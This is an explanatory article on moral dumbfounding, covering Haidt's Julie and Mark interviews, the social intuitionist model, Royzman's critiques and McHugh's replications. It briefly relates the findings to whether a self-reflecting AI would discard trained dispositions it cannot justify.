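# Moral dumbfounding and the persistence of values people cannot justify

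## What moral dumbfounding is and how it was first observed

Moral dumbfounding occurs when someone keeps a moral judgment but cannot give a reason for it, usually after another person has rebutted their first reasons. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy, described it under that name in 2000. Psychologists and philosophers have argued since then about whether it shows that moral judgments come from something other than reasoning, and some doubt that it occurs.

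The best-known example is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who are college students spending part of the summer in France. One night, alone in a cabin by the sea, they agree to have sex because they expect to enjoy it and have never tried it. Julie already takes the pill, and Mark also wears a condom. They both enjoy it but decide not to do it again. They tell nobody, and they feel closer to each other afterwards. People who hear the story are then asked whether it was all right for Julie and Mark to have sex.

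*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) reports that most people immediately say the act was wrong and only then look for reasons. A common reason is that the two might have a child with genetic abnormalities. The interviewer agrees that this would be a problem if they were going to have children, points out that they used two forms of birth control, and asks whether the act was therefore fine. Haidt told the philosopher Tamler Sommers in a 2005 interview, *Jonathan Haidt*, that nobody changes their mind when reminded of the contraception. People concede the point and give another reason, often that sex will damage the relationship. The interviewer replies that it brought the two closer. When they run out of reasons, some people laugh out of embarrassment and puzzlement, and many end by saying that they can't explain why the act is wrong but know that it is.

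Each detail in the story rules out a familiar objection. Haidt and his colleagues explain in their original manuscript, quoted in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015), that they wrote the story to keep people from justifying moral condemnation by pointing to harm, as people in Western cultures commonly do. A story like this, in which a shocking act hurts nobody, is called a harmless-taboo scenario. Royzman and colleagues think, however, that many listeners do not believe the act was harmless.

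### The definition and the two indicators

The 2000 manuscript defines dumbfounding as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons". In the doctoral thesis *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, McHugh (2018) divides this definition into four elements: stubbornness, puzzlement, keeping the judgment, and lacking reasons for it. McHugh treats the first two as by-products. A person who keeps a judgment after running out of reasons will look stubborn to others, and may well be puzzled if they notice they have run out. Later writers mostly define dumbfounding by the two core elements alone, keeping the judgment and lacking reasons for it. Stubbornness and puzzlement still help to distinguish a person who has failed to find a reason from one who refuses to give one.

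Researchers look for two indicators of moral dumbfounding. One is an admission of having no reason, where the person says that the act is wrong but that they cannot think why. The other is an unsupported declaration, such as "it's just wrong" or "because it's incest", which repeats the verdict instead of giving a reason.

Admissions are the stricter and less disputed measure. People may make an unsupported declaration because they have run out of reasons, but they may also be stating a rule that they think needs no further support, much as someone might say that lying is wrong and leave it there. Royzman and colleagues take such statements seriously as moral positions. Because of this dispute, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, counted only admissions when they looked for dumbfounding outside Western countries. In one online sample from *Searching for moral dumbfounding*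 (2017), the rate of dumbfounding was 16% on admissions alone and 24% once the researchers added the unsupported declarations that people typed in their own words.

### The experiment of 2000

Haidt had come across something similar in 1993, when he, Koller and Dias asked people in the United States and Brazil about acts that were offensive but harmless. In one, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. In another, someone cuts up the national flag and cleans the bathroom with it. Most participants said that nobody was hurt, but they still usually called the acts wrong. Some could add only that you are not supposed to cut up the flag. How much it would bother participants to watch an act predicted their verdicts better than their claims about harmful consequences did. These poorly justified verdicts were a side observation in a study comparing nationalities, ages and social classes,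 whereas the 2000 experiment was designed to elicit them.

The study's participants were undergraduates at the University of Virginia, and Astuti and Bloch (2015) describe their tasks in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*. The students judged three stories. One was the Heinz dilemma, a standard tool of moral psychology, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug that might save his dying wife. Another was about Julie and Mark. The third was about cannibalism; in the version that McHugh and colleagues later used, a research assistant in a pathology lab takes home and eats flesh from a cadaver that the lab is about to discard. The experimenter also made two requests that the students could refuse: to drink from a glass of juice after he had dipped a sterilised cockroach into it, and to sign over their soul, which would be his after their death.

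The researchers expected participants to respond differently to the Heinz dilemma than to the other four tasks. The dilemma sets a wife's life against a druggist's property, and a person can weigh the two and argue for either side. The researchers expected the other tasks to produce a strong, immediate reaction without a good argument to support it.

Murphy, then an honours student, ran the interviews. The interviewer followed a script and argued against whatever each student said. If a student condemned Julie and Mark, the interviewer mainly replied that they had done no harm and that an act is not wrong merely because it is disgusting. At the end the students filled in a questionnaire, which McHugh and colleagues have since reused. On seven-point scales, people rate how sure they are of their judgment, how far they have changed their minds, how confused and irritated they feel, and how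 much the judgment rests on reasoning and how much on gut feeling.

Students defended their answers on Heinz better than those on incest and cannibalism. On the taboo stories they more often admitted to having no reason or fell back on unsupported declarations. Astuti and Bloch describe them returning repeatedly to the question, recognising their own arguments as dead ends, fidgeting, laughing nervously and growing frustrated. Few changed their verdict. The share who said that what Julie and Mark did was all right rose from 20% at the start to 32% by the end, a difference of three or four people in a sample of about 30. Haidt's remark to Sommers that people never relent is therefore a little too strong as a description of the whole interview.

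Royzman and colleagues note that these figures imply a dumbfounding rate of 68%, the share of students who still did not approve at the end. That count is generous because it includes everyone who went on disapproving, even students who may have thought they still had a perfectly good reason and had merely failed to convince the interviewer. The same students could defend their judgments about the Heinz dilemma, which shows that an argumentative interviewer is not enough to leave people speechless. But the Heinz dilemma offers usable reasons on both sides, while the researchers had designed the taboo stories to remove the usual reasons, so some of the difference in how well people argued came from the stories themselves.

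Later discussions often leave out the students' refusals to drink the juice or sign the soul contract, though these are a useful part of the result. Declining a drink is not a moral judgment, yet according to Astuti and Bloch, students could not explain these refusals either. This suggests that people can hold on to reactions they cannot defend even when morality is not involved. McHugh and colleagues similarly suggest that dumbfounding might appear with any way of classifying things that a person has made habitual, never having examined the reasons for it.

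Haidt told Sommers that some students were flustered and kept searching for a reason, while others were what Murphy called "comfortably dumbfounded" and said with complete composure that they didn't know why it was wrong, it just was. Haidt connects this difference with a trait psychologists call need for cognition, roughly how much a person needs to think things through and understand them. In another interview study, by Haidt and Hersh in 2001, conservatives stuttered and said "I don't know" more than liberals did on particular questions of sexual morality.

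For almost two decades, this widely cited experiment was nearly all the direct evidence of moral dumbfounding, but it was thinly documented. Lund University's psychology department issued it as a 29-page report, *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), but most authors cite an unpublished manuscript with Haidt as first author. Neither version was peer reviewed. McHugh gives the final sample as 30 and points out that Haidt and his colleagues never settled on a single measure of dumbfounding. They reported how many students admitted to having no reason, but did not say whether this was their count of dumbfounded students, or how they would identify stubbornness or puzzlement.

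### The social intuitionist model

The experiment became famous because Haidt used it a year later in a dispute between two accounts of moral judgment. Rationalists hold that moral judgments rest on reasons or principles. In psychology, this was the tradition of Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg. Kohlberg used the Heinz dilemma to trace how moral reasoning develops from childhood on. Intuitionists hold that moral judgments arise from quick intuitions and that the reasons mostly come afterwards. They follow the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought people derive moral judgments from sentiment, much as they do judgments of beauty.

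Haidt's social intuitionist model depends on three definitions. A moral judgment is an evaluation of someone's actions or character against virtues that a culture treats as obligatory for everyone, or for everyone of a certain kind. Moral reasoning is conscious, step-by-step mental work that transforms information about people to reach such a judgment. A moral intuition is the sudden appearance of a moral judgment in the mind, together with a feeling of good or bad, without any awareness of having searched, weighed evidence or inferred anything. Haidt insists that intuition is also a form of cognition. He contrasts fast, automatic thinking whose workings stay hidden with slow thinking that a person can partly observe.

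Haidt's model has four core links. Suppose a student hears about Julie and Mark. She feels a flash of revulsion and immediately judges that they did wrong, which Haidt calls the intuitive judgment link. When someone asks her why, she looks for arguments, but only for the side she has already taken. This is post hoc reasoning. If she tells a friend her arguments, they may change his mind, which Haidt calls reasoned persuasion. Haidt thinks that when this happens, it is because her words trigger a new intuition in the friend, and that the logic itself has little effect. Her verdict may also sway her friend without any argument, because people absorb the judgments of those around them. This is social persuasion. The friend can respond with his own intuitions and arguments, and the cycle repeats. Within these four links, reasoning does affect moral judgment, but only through other people.

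Haidt adds two links that he expects to be rarer. People sometimes reason their way to a conclusion against their first intuition, mostly when the intuition is weak and they have attention to spare. If the intuition is strong, he thinks they usually end up with a double attitude, voicing the reasoned conclusion while still feeling the old reaction. People can also form a new intuition privately, typically by imagining themselves in someone else's place, and then have to decide between the two intuitions. He allows that philosophers may do both more than most people.

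Dumbfounding matters to Haidt's model because the rationalist account and his own predict different endings to the interview. On the rationalist account, the listener considers harm, rights and fairness as a judge would, and acquits Julie and Mark if nothing counts against them. On Haidt's account, the listener has already reached a verdict and defends it as a lawyer would, so rebutting the arguments doesn't change the verdict. In Haidt's title, judgment is the dog and reasoning is the tail. He compares expecting to change people's minds by rebutting their arguments to wagging a dog's tail by hand to make it happy.

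Intuitionists would predict that people keep a moral judgment after their arguments for it fail. Rationalists could predict this too, if the person had a reason that never came up in the interview or that the interviewer was wrong to rule out. Most of Haidt's 2001 article draws on other research to support his model. This research covers the snap impressions people form of strangers, their one-sided search for evidence, the false explanations they give of their own behaviour, and psychopaths, who can reason well but do not care. Haidt offered the model as a plausible alternative and said it was not an established fact. He meant it to describe only how people do judge. He was wary of relying on intuition to decide how they ought to judge, and cited work by Baron showing that people who follow their moral intuitions can bring about disastrous results in public policy.

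### What "no reason" can mean

When a student says "I have no reason," the interviewer directly observes only that the student cannot state one at that moment. That inability is easily confused with two other claims, that no reason is causing the judgment and that no reason would justify it.

People may give reasons for a moral judgment that played no part in producing it. Haidt suggests that some opponents of abortion believe life begins at conception because they already feel abortion is wrong, and then cite that belief as their reason. People may also fail to state what led them to a judgment. The anthropologists Astuti and Bloch found that villagers in Madagascar expect incest to bring *loza*, or calamity, on a whole community, in the form of failed crops, overturned canoes and dead children. When asked why, the villagers gave many partial answers, none of which satisfied even them. Astuti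 and Bloch think the villagers are troubled by the idea of a society in which kinship has no fixed rules, which hardly fits as an answer to a question about two particular people. They suggest that the Virginia students were in a similar position. They base this interpretation on long fieldwork and did not test it on any students, but it describes how someone could have something like a reason and still be unable to state it.

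According to *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, a later review, Haidt reasoned from the students' silence that if people cannot articulate valid reasons for condemning an act, perhaps reasoning never drove the condemnation. The interview alone does not justify this conclusion, because it shows what reasons people can state, not what causes their judgments.

Whether a value is justified is also a separate question from whether its holder can justify it. Royzman and colleagues cite an old argument by Taylor and Wolfram about a person who is simply committed to telling the truth. Telling the truth may serve the general good even if this person has never noticed, and the commitment would then have a justification that its holder could not give. Someone can also give a fluent, sincere reason that justifies nothing. And a person may run out of justifications for a value that nobody finds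 strange, as Haidt did when he told Sommers that people in authority ought to look after those beneath them and Sommers asked what made that true. After a few tries, Haidt remarked that he now felt like a subject in one of his own experiments. He kept the value but settled on the answer that nothing makes it true beyond the kind of creatures people are.

### What "reflection" can mean

The word "reflection" also needs care, because people can examine their judgments in at least three different settings. In one, somebody disputes what you said, you have to reply on the spot, and the exchange is over within the hour. The 2000 experiment tested only this setting. Haidt warned that a stranger who contests every answer forces people to argue more than they ordinarily would, and that making people search for reasons can temporarily shift their attitudes. He was writing about the interviews that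 rationalists used, but the warning applies equally to his own.

A person can also think for a few minutes without an opponent, and is then free to consider that the first reaction was mistaken. Haidt's model allows for this in its two rarer links. He expected that such private thinking would seldom overturn a strong intuition, but this was a hypothesis when he wrote it, and the 2000 experiment did not test it.

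The slowest kind is revising one's values over months or years in response to experience and other people's lives. Haidt gave Sommers an example of this too. His first emotional reaction to the treatment of women in Hindu and Muslim societies was negative, and it took him a while to get over that and see his reaction as an American one. Sommers asked whether he was now making excuses for some practices and not for others. Haidt called it an excellent question and said he had never looked at it from that side. Someone might hold a judgment through an hour of rebuttal but give it up over several years, or waver during the interview and return to the judgment by the next morning.

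These distinctions bear on the dissolution claim, which is that an AI that reflects on itself will discard the trained dispositions for which it finds no reason. A disposition is a stable tendency to judge or act in a certain way, whether or not its holder can explain or endorse it, and training gives AI systems many of them. Human dumbfounding seems to count against the claim, because the people in Haidt's interviews were able to reason, looked for a reason, and admitted they had found none, yet mostly kept their judgment.

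## The case that dumbfounded people do have reasons

That argument works only if the people in Haidt's interviews had no reason for their judgment. Royzman and colleagues think nearly all such people have one. They argue that most listeners do not believe Julie and Mark's act was harmless, and that many also think it is wrong to break a moral norm even when nobody gets hurt, but that the interview discourages them from giving either reason.

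They give the example of Bernie, who offers a can of tuna to his officemate Cassie. She declines because she eats only dolphin-free tuna and the label doesn't mention dolphins. Bernie has researched this and tells her that dolphins do not associate with the species in the can, so it is dolphin-free by default. Cassie follows his reasoning and still refuses. She would be unreasonable if dolphins were her only concern and she trusted Bernie completely. But she may doubt his research, or have a private rule against taking gifts from colleagues, and then she has a reason that she has not voiced. Because her refusal looks the same either way, a researcher cannot show that somebody lacks a reason from their answers under questioning alone. The researcher also has to find out what the person believes and which principles they hold.

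Two possible reasons matter most in this dispute: that the act is wrong because it does or could cause harm (the harm principle), and that breaking a moral norm is wrong even without harm (the norm principle). Someone who condemned Julie and Mark while thinking neither principle applied to them would be a much clearer case of dumbfounding than someone who merely ran out of things to say.

### Whether listeners believe the story

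In their first study, Royzman and colleagues gave the story to 24 undergraduates during a class break. They asked the students to rate how believable four of the story's assurances were, from 0 to 100, but not whether the act was wrong. The students readily accepted that the siblings would keep the secret (an average of 83) but doubted that they would never have sex again (37). They mostly rejected the assurance that the relationship would not suffer (25), and gave the lowest rating, 20, to the claim that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them. Every student rated at least one of the four assurances at 40 or below.

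Nobody had asked these students for a verdict, so they were not defending one aloud, though they may have formed one as they read. The question about consequences was also so broad that a student who expected only one awkward family dinner could honestly say that some bad consequence was likely.

The researchers' general explanation for this disbelief is that people bring their knowledge of the world into fiction and find it hard to set aside. They cite a 1980 experiment by Anderson, Lepper and Ross in which participants read invented cases suggesting that risk-taking makes someone either a better firefighter or a worse one. The experimenters then thoroughly discredited the cases, but the participants' later judgments hardly changed. If listeners to the Julie and Mark story are like these participants, they too are holding on to a belief after losing the support for it, but it is a belief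 about harm, not a moral judgment. The listeners have a better defence, however, because a storyteller's assurance about two invented people is no evidence about what incest does to real families.

### Reasons withdrawn under questioning

Haidt could reply that listeners start out sceptical and that the interviewer's arguments then remove their doubts. To test this, Royzman and colleagues interviewed another 28 students individually, following Haidt's procedure with some deliberate changes. Twenty-one said that what Julie and Mark did was not OK. Each of them had a booklet listing five reasons related to harm. Two were that the act *would* harm the siblings or those close to them, two were that it *could have* harmed them, and the fifth was inbreeding. Students could choose any number of these and add their own. Anyone who found no good reason could choose a sixth option, which began "I don't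 have a strong reason at this point" and added that they just felt it was wrong.

The interviewer's main argument, that no harm was done, addresses only the claim that the act would cause harm, not the claim that it could have. Similarly, someone who condemns drunk driving need not change their mind on hearing that a particular driver got home safely.

The interviewer went through the siblings' precautions and concluded that it was "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". Two of the 21 students had already chosen the sixth option and did not hear this. None of the 19 who heard it changed their verdict. The interviewer then asked for reasons again, reminding the students that there was no harm. The average number of reasons listed fell from about two to 0.28, and 15 of the 21 said they had no strong reason. Students frowned and said it was confusing. To an observer, this would have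 looked like a replication of Haidt's result.

On the booklet's last page, the students said whether they could now believe the story's assurances. Although they had stopped citing harm, none of the 21 could believe that there would be no bad consequences, and 19 could not believe that the relationship would be unharmed.

The students had also withdrawn reasons that the interviewer never answered. Ten had appealed to moral norms in their own words. Six of them began with unsupported declarations such as "It's immoral", but gave something more like an argument when asked to elaborate. One said that incest is inherently immoral and that this was incest. Seven of the ten still said they had no strong reason after hearing a speech that was almost entirely about harm.

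When the experimenter pointed out the mismatch to 17 students, all agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Six could not explain why they had. Most of the others said they had felt pressured or had thought they were required to answer as though there had been no harm. Royzman and colleagues compare saying that one has no reason to making a false confession. People try to be cooperative in conversation, and they tend to defer to whoever is in charge. A student who keeps mentioning harm after the experimenter has said there was none risks seeming rude or slow.

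This is good evidence that people can say they have no strong reason while holding a belief that would give them one. It is less certain how well this explains the 2000 experiment. Haidt and his colleagues did not report the exact words their interviewer used, so we can only conjecture that their students heard a similar instruction. Saying that one has no *strong* reason also concedes less than saying that one has no reason. And deference could explain the students' later retraction too. They had given way when an experimenter told them there was no harm, and they may have given way again when told they were being inconsistent.

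In his lecture notes *Moral Psychology*, Butterfill is unconvinced by this attempt at replication because Haidt compared the taboo stories with the Heinz dilemma. Royzman's students heard only about Julie and Mark, so the study cannot show whether the same pressure would also have silenced them about Heinz.

### Counting the people without a reason

Royzman and colleagues next tried to measure how common dumbfounding is after excluding everyone who has a reason. They gave 53 undergraduates three surveys over a semester. In the first, the students read the story, judged whether the act was OK and said why. Four weeks later they chose between the principle that breaking an established moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone and the principle that it is wrong even if it harms nobody. They then said whether they could believe that the siblings' relationship would not suffer and that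 there would be no bad consequences. The gap made students less likely to choose a principle or belief merely to justify their earlier verdict.

The researchers used these answers to exclude participants who already had a reason. They counted people as having a reason if they chose the norm principle or doubted either assurance about harm.

| Step | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Completed the surveys | 53 |
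| Believed both assurances and thought norm-breaking wrong only if it harms someone | 14 |
| Judged the act not OK | 4 |
| Meant this as their own moral judgment | 3 |
| Kept the judgment, and the conflict, after an interview | 1 |

The interviews with the four students were gentler than Haidt's. The interviewer showed each student a summary of their earlier answers, asked whether they still agreed, and invited them to revise anything. The interviewer pointed out the conflict between the answers only if the student changed nothing. One man explained that by "not OK" he had meant that society disapproved, not that he did. One woman changed her judgment of Julie and Mark. The other woman kept hers but gave up the principle that norm-breaking is wrong only when it causes harm. The other man agreed that his answers conflicted but did not resolve the conflict. The researchers counted only him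 as dumbfounded, a rate of 1 in 53, or 1.9%, compared with the 68% implied by the original experiment.

Much of that drop comes from the exclusion criteria. About 36 of the 53 students condemned the act, and all but four of them counted as having a reason under those criteria. Later researchers object that this excludes too many people, since somebody can agree with a principle that had nothing to do with their verdict. The percentage also depends on the denominator. Of the 14 students who had neither reason, four (29%) initially condemned the act, and three of those four meant it as a personal judgment.

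The two women show what can happen to unsupported judgments on reflection, which here meant a short review of one's own answers. Both noticed the same conflict, but one gave up her judgment and the other changed her principle. An intuitionist could say that the second woman did what Haidt would expect, by keeping her judgment and adopting a principle to fit it. A rationalist could answer that she had held the norm principle all along and had chosen the wrong statement in the survey. A single interview isn't enough to tell which reading is right.

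### Reasons the interviewer does not accept

The philosopher Daniel Jacobson argued in *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Stupefaction* (2012) that the contraception in the story is beside the point. As Royzman and colleagues quote him, the real danger is that the siblings will do "irreparable harm to their relationship". On this view, Julie and Mark were reckless because they risked something valuable for an evening's amusement, and the good outcome does not excuse them. Jacobson also points out that almost every moral tradition in Western philosophy could condemn the act. It might break a duty, show bad character, or violate a rule that benefits everyone when people follow it. An interviewer who says that no harm was done has not answered any of these objections.

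Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, tested the idea about risk on much larger samples of Americans recruited online. In the first experiment, 238 people read the cannibalism story and a version of the Julie and Mark story in which the two are first cousins. They rated how likely it was that each act could have had harmful consequences, and then how wrong it was. People who saw more risk judged the acts more harshly. The correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect match, was 0.64 for the cousins story and 0.42 for the cannibalism story. Two more experiments, with 205 and 200 people, gave correlations between 0.54 and 0.63 across six stories, including one about a man who has sex with a dead coyote and another about a passionate kiss between adult siblings.

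The researchers ran a fourth experiment with 636 people to test whether the thought of risk causes condemnation, which correlations like these do not show. Some people read three ways the act could have caused harm. For the cousins, the contraception could have failed, sex could have damaged their relationship, or friends and family could have found out. Others read three neutral ways things could have gone differently, such as a trip to Switzerland instead of France. On a seven-point scale of wrongness, the cousins' act averaged 5.04 among people who had read about possible harms and 4.57 among the rest. For the cannibalism, the averages were 6.46 and 6.11.

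These differences are small, at 0.23 and 0.29 standard deviations, but they show that thinking about possible harm can make people judge somewhat more harshly. It is unclear how much of the original condemnation came from such thoughts, since people who had read only about Switzerland were already well above the middle of the scale. Stanley and colleagues also did not ask anyone to defend a judgment, so they did not observe dumbfounded people. They supply a reason that such people might have and that the interviewer's assurances do not refute. They acknowledge, however, that driving sober to the shops also puts other people at some risk, and nobody condemns that. A person who appeals to risk therefore still has to explain why this risk was too great, and the researchers do not try to say how much risk is acceptable.

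Other critics fault the question put to the students. Kronqvist and Elgabsi (2023), in *Dumbfounded by the Facts?*, argue that many listeners take the first fact in the story, that Julie and Mark are brother and sister, to be the reason the act was wrong. One of Haidt's participants gave this reason, replying that incest is wrong anyway. The interviewer treats the siblings' kinship as incidental and their consent as central. Kronqvist and Elgabsi suggest that listeners are unsure whether to see the event as incest or as consensual sex between adults, and they call these listeners "conceptually confounded". They also observe that asking whether the act was "OK" is different from asking whether it was "wrong", and that Haidt has used both wordings. The wording can mislead, as it did with the student who took "not OK" as a report of what society thinks. Astuti and Bloch object that the interview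 makes students act as though each of them had created the moral rules and must have a good argument for them.

Royzman and colleagues also find it odd that the interviewer was scripted to reply that disgust does not make an act wrong, since Haidt's later work treats purity as a moral value. One purity item on his questionnaire states that people should not do disgusting things even if no one is harmed. Someone who holds that value has a reason to condemn Julie and Mark, but the interviewer was scripted to reject that reason. Royzman and colleagues also argue that people have a perfectly good reason to refuse the juice in the cockroach task, because drinking it would be unpleasant.

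Royzman and colleagues also tested Haidt's story about cleaning a bathroom with the flag. Only seven of 26 students at the University of Pennsylvania thought this was wrong, and those who did cited respect for what the flag represents. The researchers therefore predict that dumbfounding will be even harder to find among people with more traditional moral views, because those people have more kinds of reasons to draw on.

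These arguments set different standards for what counts as a reason. "It could have damaged their relationship" identifies a possible harm, whereas "Incest is wrong" adds little to the verdict, and an intuitionist may fairly ask why the person accepts that rule. Most of the students who endorsed the norm principle did explain it further, and about 71% of their explanations appealed to bad consequences in general. But justification has to stop somewhere, and a person who cannot justify their most basic rule still has a reason for the judgments that follow from it.

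### Whether belief in harm comes before the judgment

An intuitionist can accept that listeners believe the act was harmful but deny that this belief produced their verdict. The listeners may have first felt that the act was wrong and then concluded that something bad must follow from it. According to Royzman and colleagues, Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward found in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014) that people quickly and automatically infer harm when they see a wrong, even in acts such as sexually defiling a corpse. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017) builds on this idea, proposing that people understand immorality as someone damaging a vulnerable victim and that no wrong is intuitively harmless.

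This work both supports and weakens the case against dumbfounding. If people perceive harm at once, they did not invent it when the interviewer asked for a reason. But if they infer the harm from their judgment that the act is wrong, they did not reason from the harm to that judgment. Gray, MacCormack and colleagues (2022), in *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment*, describe harm itself as an intuitive perception. If a judgment rests on such a perception, people have not reasoned to it from principles, as the rationalist picture holds, but they do have an objection to the act in mind.

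Researchers also dispute what counts as harm. A critique published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology accuses Gray and his colleagues of a "bait-and-switch", because a weak version of their hypothesis expands harm to include personal, group, institutional and spiritual harm. If any bad effect on anything is a harm, no one could write a story about a harmless taboo act, and we would learn little from finding that people see harm in such an act.

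Royzman and colleagues accept that many of their interviewees may have inferred that the act was harmful because they thought it was wrong, but argue that the beliefs were still sincere. In the three-survey study, students who doubted the assurances did not score higher on scales of giving socially approved answers or wanting to be consistent. Wherever their beliefs came from, the students held them, yet still said they had no strong reason. An interviewer who takes such statements at face value will therefore count people as lacking reasons when they have some.

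The reply succeeds as a criticism of Haidt's measure, but it does not support the researchers' stronger conclusion that people's reactions are "wholly in line with the rationalist model of moral judgment". A person who condemns the act, infers from its wrongness that it is harmful, and then cites the harm has a sincere reason, but is also doing what Haidt calls post hoc reasoning.

Their data on what predicts condemnation do not settle the order either. Among the 28 interviewees, five of the seven who did not condemn the act also expected bad consequences, so that expectation is not enough to produce condemnation. Doubt about the relationship separated the groups better. Of the 21 who condemned the act, 19 had this doubt, compared with one of the other seven. In the three-survey study, the same doubt predicted condemnation, and disgust no longer did once the researchers controlled for the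 doubt. But they measured disgust by asking about gagging, nausea and loss of appetite, six weeks after the verdict. When Stanley and colleagues asked people how disgusted they felt while reading, and asked for the verdict immediately afterwards, disgust tracked wrongness more closely than perceived risk did in five of six stories. In the story about the cousins, the correlation with wrongness was 0.80 for disgust and 0.61 for perceived risk.

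Royzman's studies also used small samples of 24, 28 and 53 undergraduates, all taking seminar-style psychology courses. The researchers report that 1 in 53 is not significantly more than zero, but with so few people, the true rate of dumbfounding by their strict criteria could be as high as about 10%. They acknowledge that larger and more varied samples might give different results, and add that Haidt's sample was just as narrow.

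## Replications that ask whether endorsed reasons drive the judgment

McHugh and several colleagues in Ireland, who have run most of the later experiments on dumbfounding, raised the objection that people can agree with a reason without having based their judgment on it. Before testing this, they needed a reliable way to produce and measure dumbfounding, because nobody had yet directly replicated the 2000 interview.

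### The interview repeated

*Searching for moral dumbfounding* reports interviews with 31 students and graduates in Limerick about four stories. Three came from the original experiment: Julie and Mark, the cannibalism story and the Heinz dilemma. The fourth was a version of the trolley problem, in which a man called Paul pushes a large man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley and save five lives. People can find arguments on either side of this story, as they can with the Heinz dilemma.

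McHugh describes two repairs to the original design. Most people approve of what Heinz does and condemn the characters in the taboo stories, so the 2000 experiment had compared people defending an approval with people defending a condemnation. The Irish researchers added an ending in which the druggist has Heinz arrested, and then discussed the druggist, whom most people do condemn. They also rewrote the cannibalism story so that donors gave their bodies for the laboratory's general use, because people in pilot interviews had sensibly objected that someone who leaves their body to research has not offered it as food.

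The interviewer challenged each judgment until the person had no more arguments. An unsupported declaration counted as dumbfounding only if the person added nothing better when the interviewer asked again. This precaution mattered because 23 of the 31 people made a declaration at some point and then gave a reason. As Royzman and colleagues had suspected, people who say "It's just wrong" often have more to say.

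Twenty-two of the 31 people were dumbfounded at least once. People admitted having no reason in 17% of the 124 conversations and made unsupported declarations in 9%, but dumbfounding varied widely between stories. The incest story, about Julie and Mark, dumbfounded 18 people, the cannibalism story 11, the trolley case three and the Heinz story nobody. Only two people ended by giving a reason for condemning the incest, while 11 ended by saying there was nothing wrong with it.

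Dumbfounded people laughed more than twice as often as those who gave reasons, and they spent more of the conversation in silence (14% against 9%). People who made admissions smiled and laughed about as much as people who made declarations, which McHugh takes as a sign that both responses express the same state. But only 11 conversations involved declarations, and a single researcher coded all the videos.

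### The interviewer removed

The next experiments used a computer because interviews are slow and expose people to the social pressure that Royzman and colleagues blame for dumbfounding. Participants read a story, rated the act, and read several counterarguments. On a final screen, they read that the act had harmed nobody and were asked how there could be anything wrong with it. They could answer that there was nothing wrong, answer that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or choose a third option that counted as dumbfounding.

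In the first version (Study 2), the third option was an unsupported declaration such as "Incest is just wrong". Of 72 students, 68 chose it at least once. For Julie and Mark, 75% chose it, and 63% did for Heinz, a scenario that had dumbfounded nobody in the interview. The researchers concluded that listing the declaration as an option had made it look like a proper answer and given participants a quick way to finish, so they stopped using this measure.

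In Study 3a the researchers changed the option to "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Among another 72 students from the same college, the rate of dumbfounding for Julie and Mark was 25%, a third of what it had been with the old wording. Across all four stories it was 20%, and in Study 3b, with 101 people recruited online, it was 16%. When the researchers also counted typed reasons that only repeated the verdict, the students' rate rose to 32%. The rate of dumbfounding therefore depends partly on which answers people can choose from, since far more people will pick a sentence that repeats their verdict than will say they have no reason.

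The difference between the stories also shrank. In Study 3a, 18% of students said they had no reason in the Heinz case and 19% in the trolley case, nearly as many as for the taboo stories. McHugh suggests that the computer task gives "something of a crude baseline" of how well people think they can justify a judgment before anyone asks them to. Under questioning, they then find reasons in the Heinz and trolley cases, but few for condemning Julie and Mark. That would explain both sets of results, though nobody has tested it by giving the same people both tasks.

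### Agreeing with a reason and judging because of it

In 2020, *Reasons or rationalizations*, by McHugh, McGann and colleagues, challenged Royzman's exclusion criteria with an example about two bored friends. John suggests a swim, and Pat declines because getting changed, dried and washed is too much effort. John then remembers that a surfing competition is on, so the beach will be crowded. "Yeah exactly!" says Pat. Pat sincerely agrees that the crowd is a reason to stay away, but he had already decided without it. Someone who condemns Julie and Mark and later agrees that their relationship might suffer could also have made the judgment without that reason.

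The researchers proposed two further requirements. If a judgment is based on a principle, the person should be able to state the principle before anyone suggests it, and should also apply it in other cases. They tested the first requirement on 110 people and both requirements on 111, then repeated the second study with 502 people recruited online.

Participants in the large study chose between Royzman's two statements about norms. They read about Julie and Mark, rated the act, and typed a reason in their own words. They then received the counterarguments, answered the three-option question, and answered Royzman's two questions about whether they could believe that the act would do no harm. Before or after all the questions about the story, they rated the behaviour of two people who do something that could harm either of them, and said whether boxing and contact team sports are wrong.

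To be fair to Royzman and colleagues, the researchers treated a typed declaration such as "it's just wrong" as a statement of the norm principle. Only people who chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" counted as dumbfounded. The results depended heavily on who else the researchers removed first:

| People removed because they already have a reason | People left | Dumbfounded | Removed despite seeing nothing wrong |
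|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 502 | 88 (17.5%) | 0 of 125 |
| Those who agree with the harm or norm principle (Royzman's rule) | 84 | 9 (10.7%) | 66 of 125 (52.8%) |
| Those who agree with a principle and also stated it unprompted | 294 | 52 (17.7%) | 7 of 125 (5.6%) |
| The same, but harm counts only if applied consistently | 345 | 69 (20.0%) | 6 of 125 (4.8%) |

The last column shows the researchers' check on whether each rule removes the right people. Both principles count against what Julie and Mark did, so a person who sees nothing wrong with the act cannot have based that verdict on either principle. A rule that classes this person as judging from a principle misclassifies them. Royzman's rule misclassified more than half of the 125 people who saw nothing wrong. The proportions were similar in the smaller studies, at 12 of 22 people and 20 of 36.

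A rule that removed nobody would score perfectly on this check, so a fairer comparison includes the 377 people who said the act was wrong. Royzman's rule removed 93% of them and 53% of those who saw nothing wrong. The second rule removed 53% and 6%, respectively. The second rule therefore separates the two groups better, and agreeing with a principle is weak evidence that someone judged by it.

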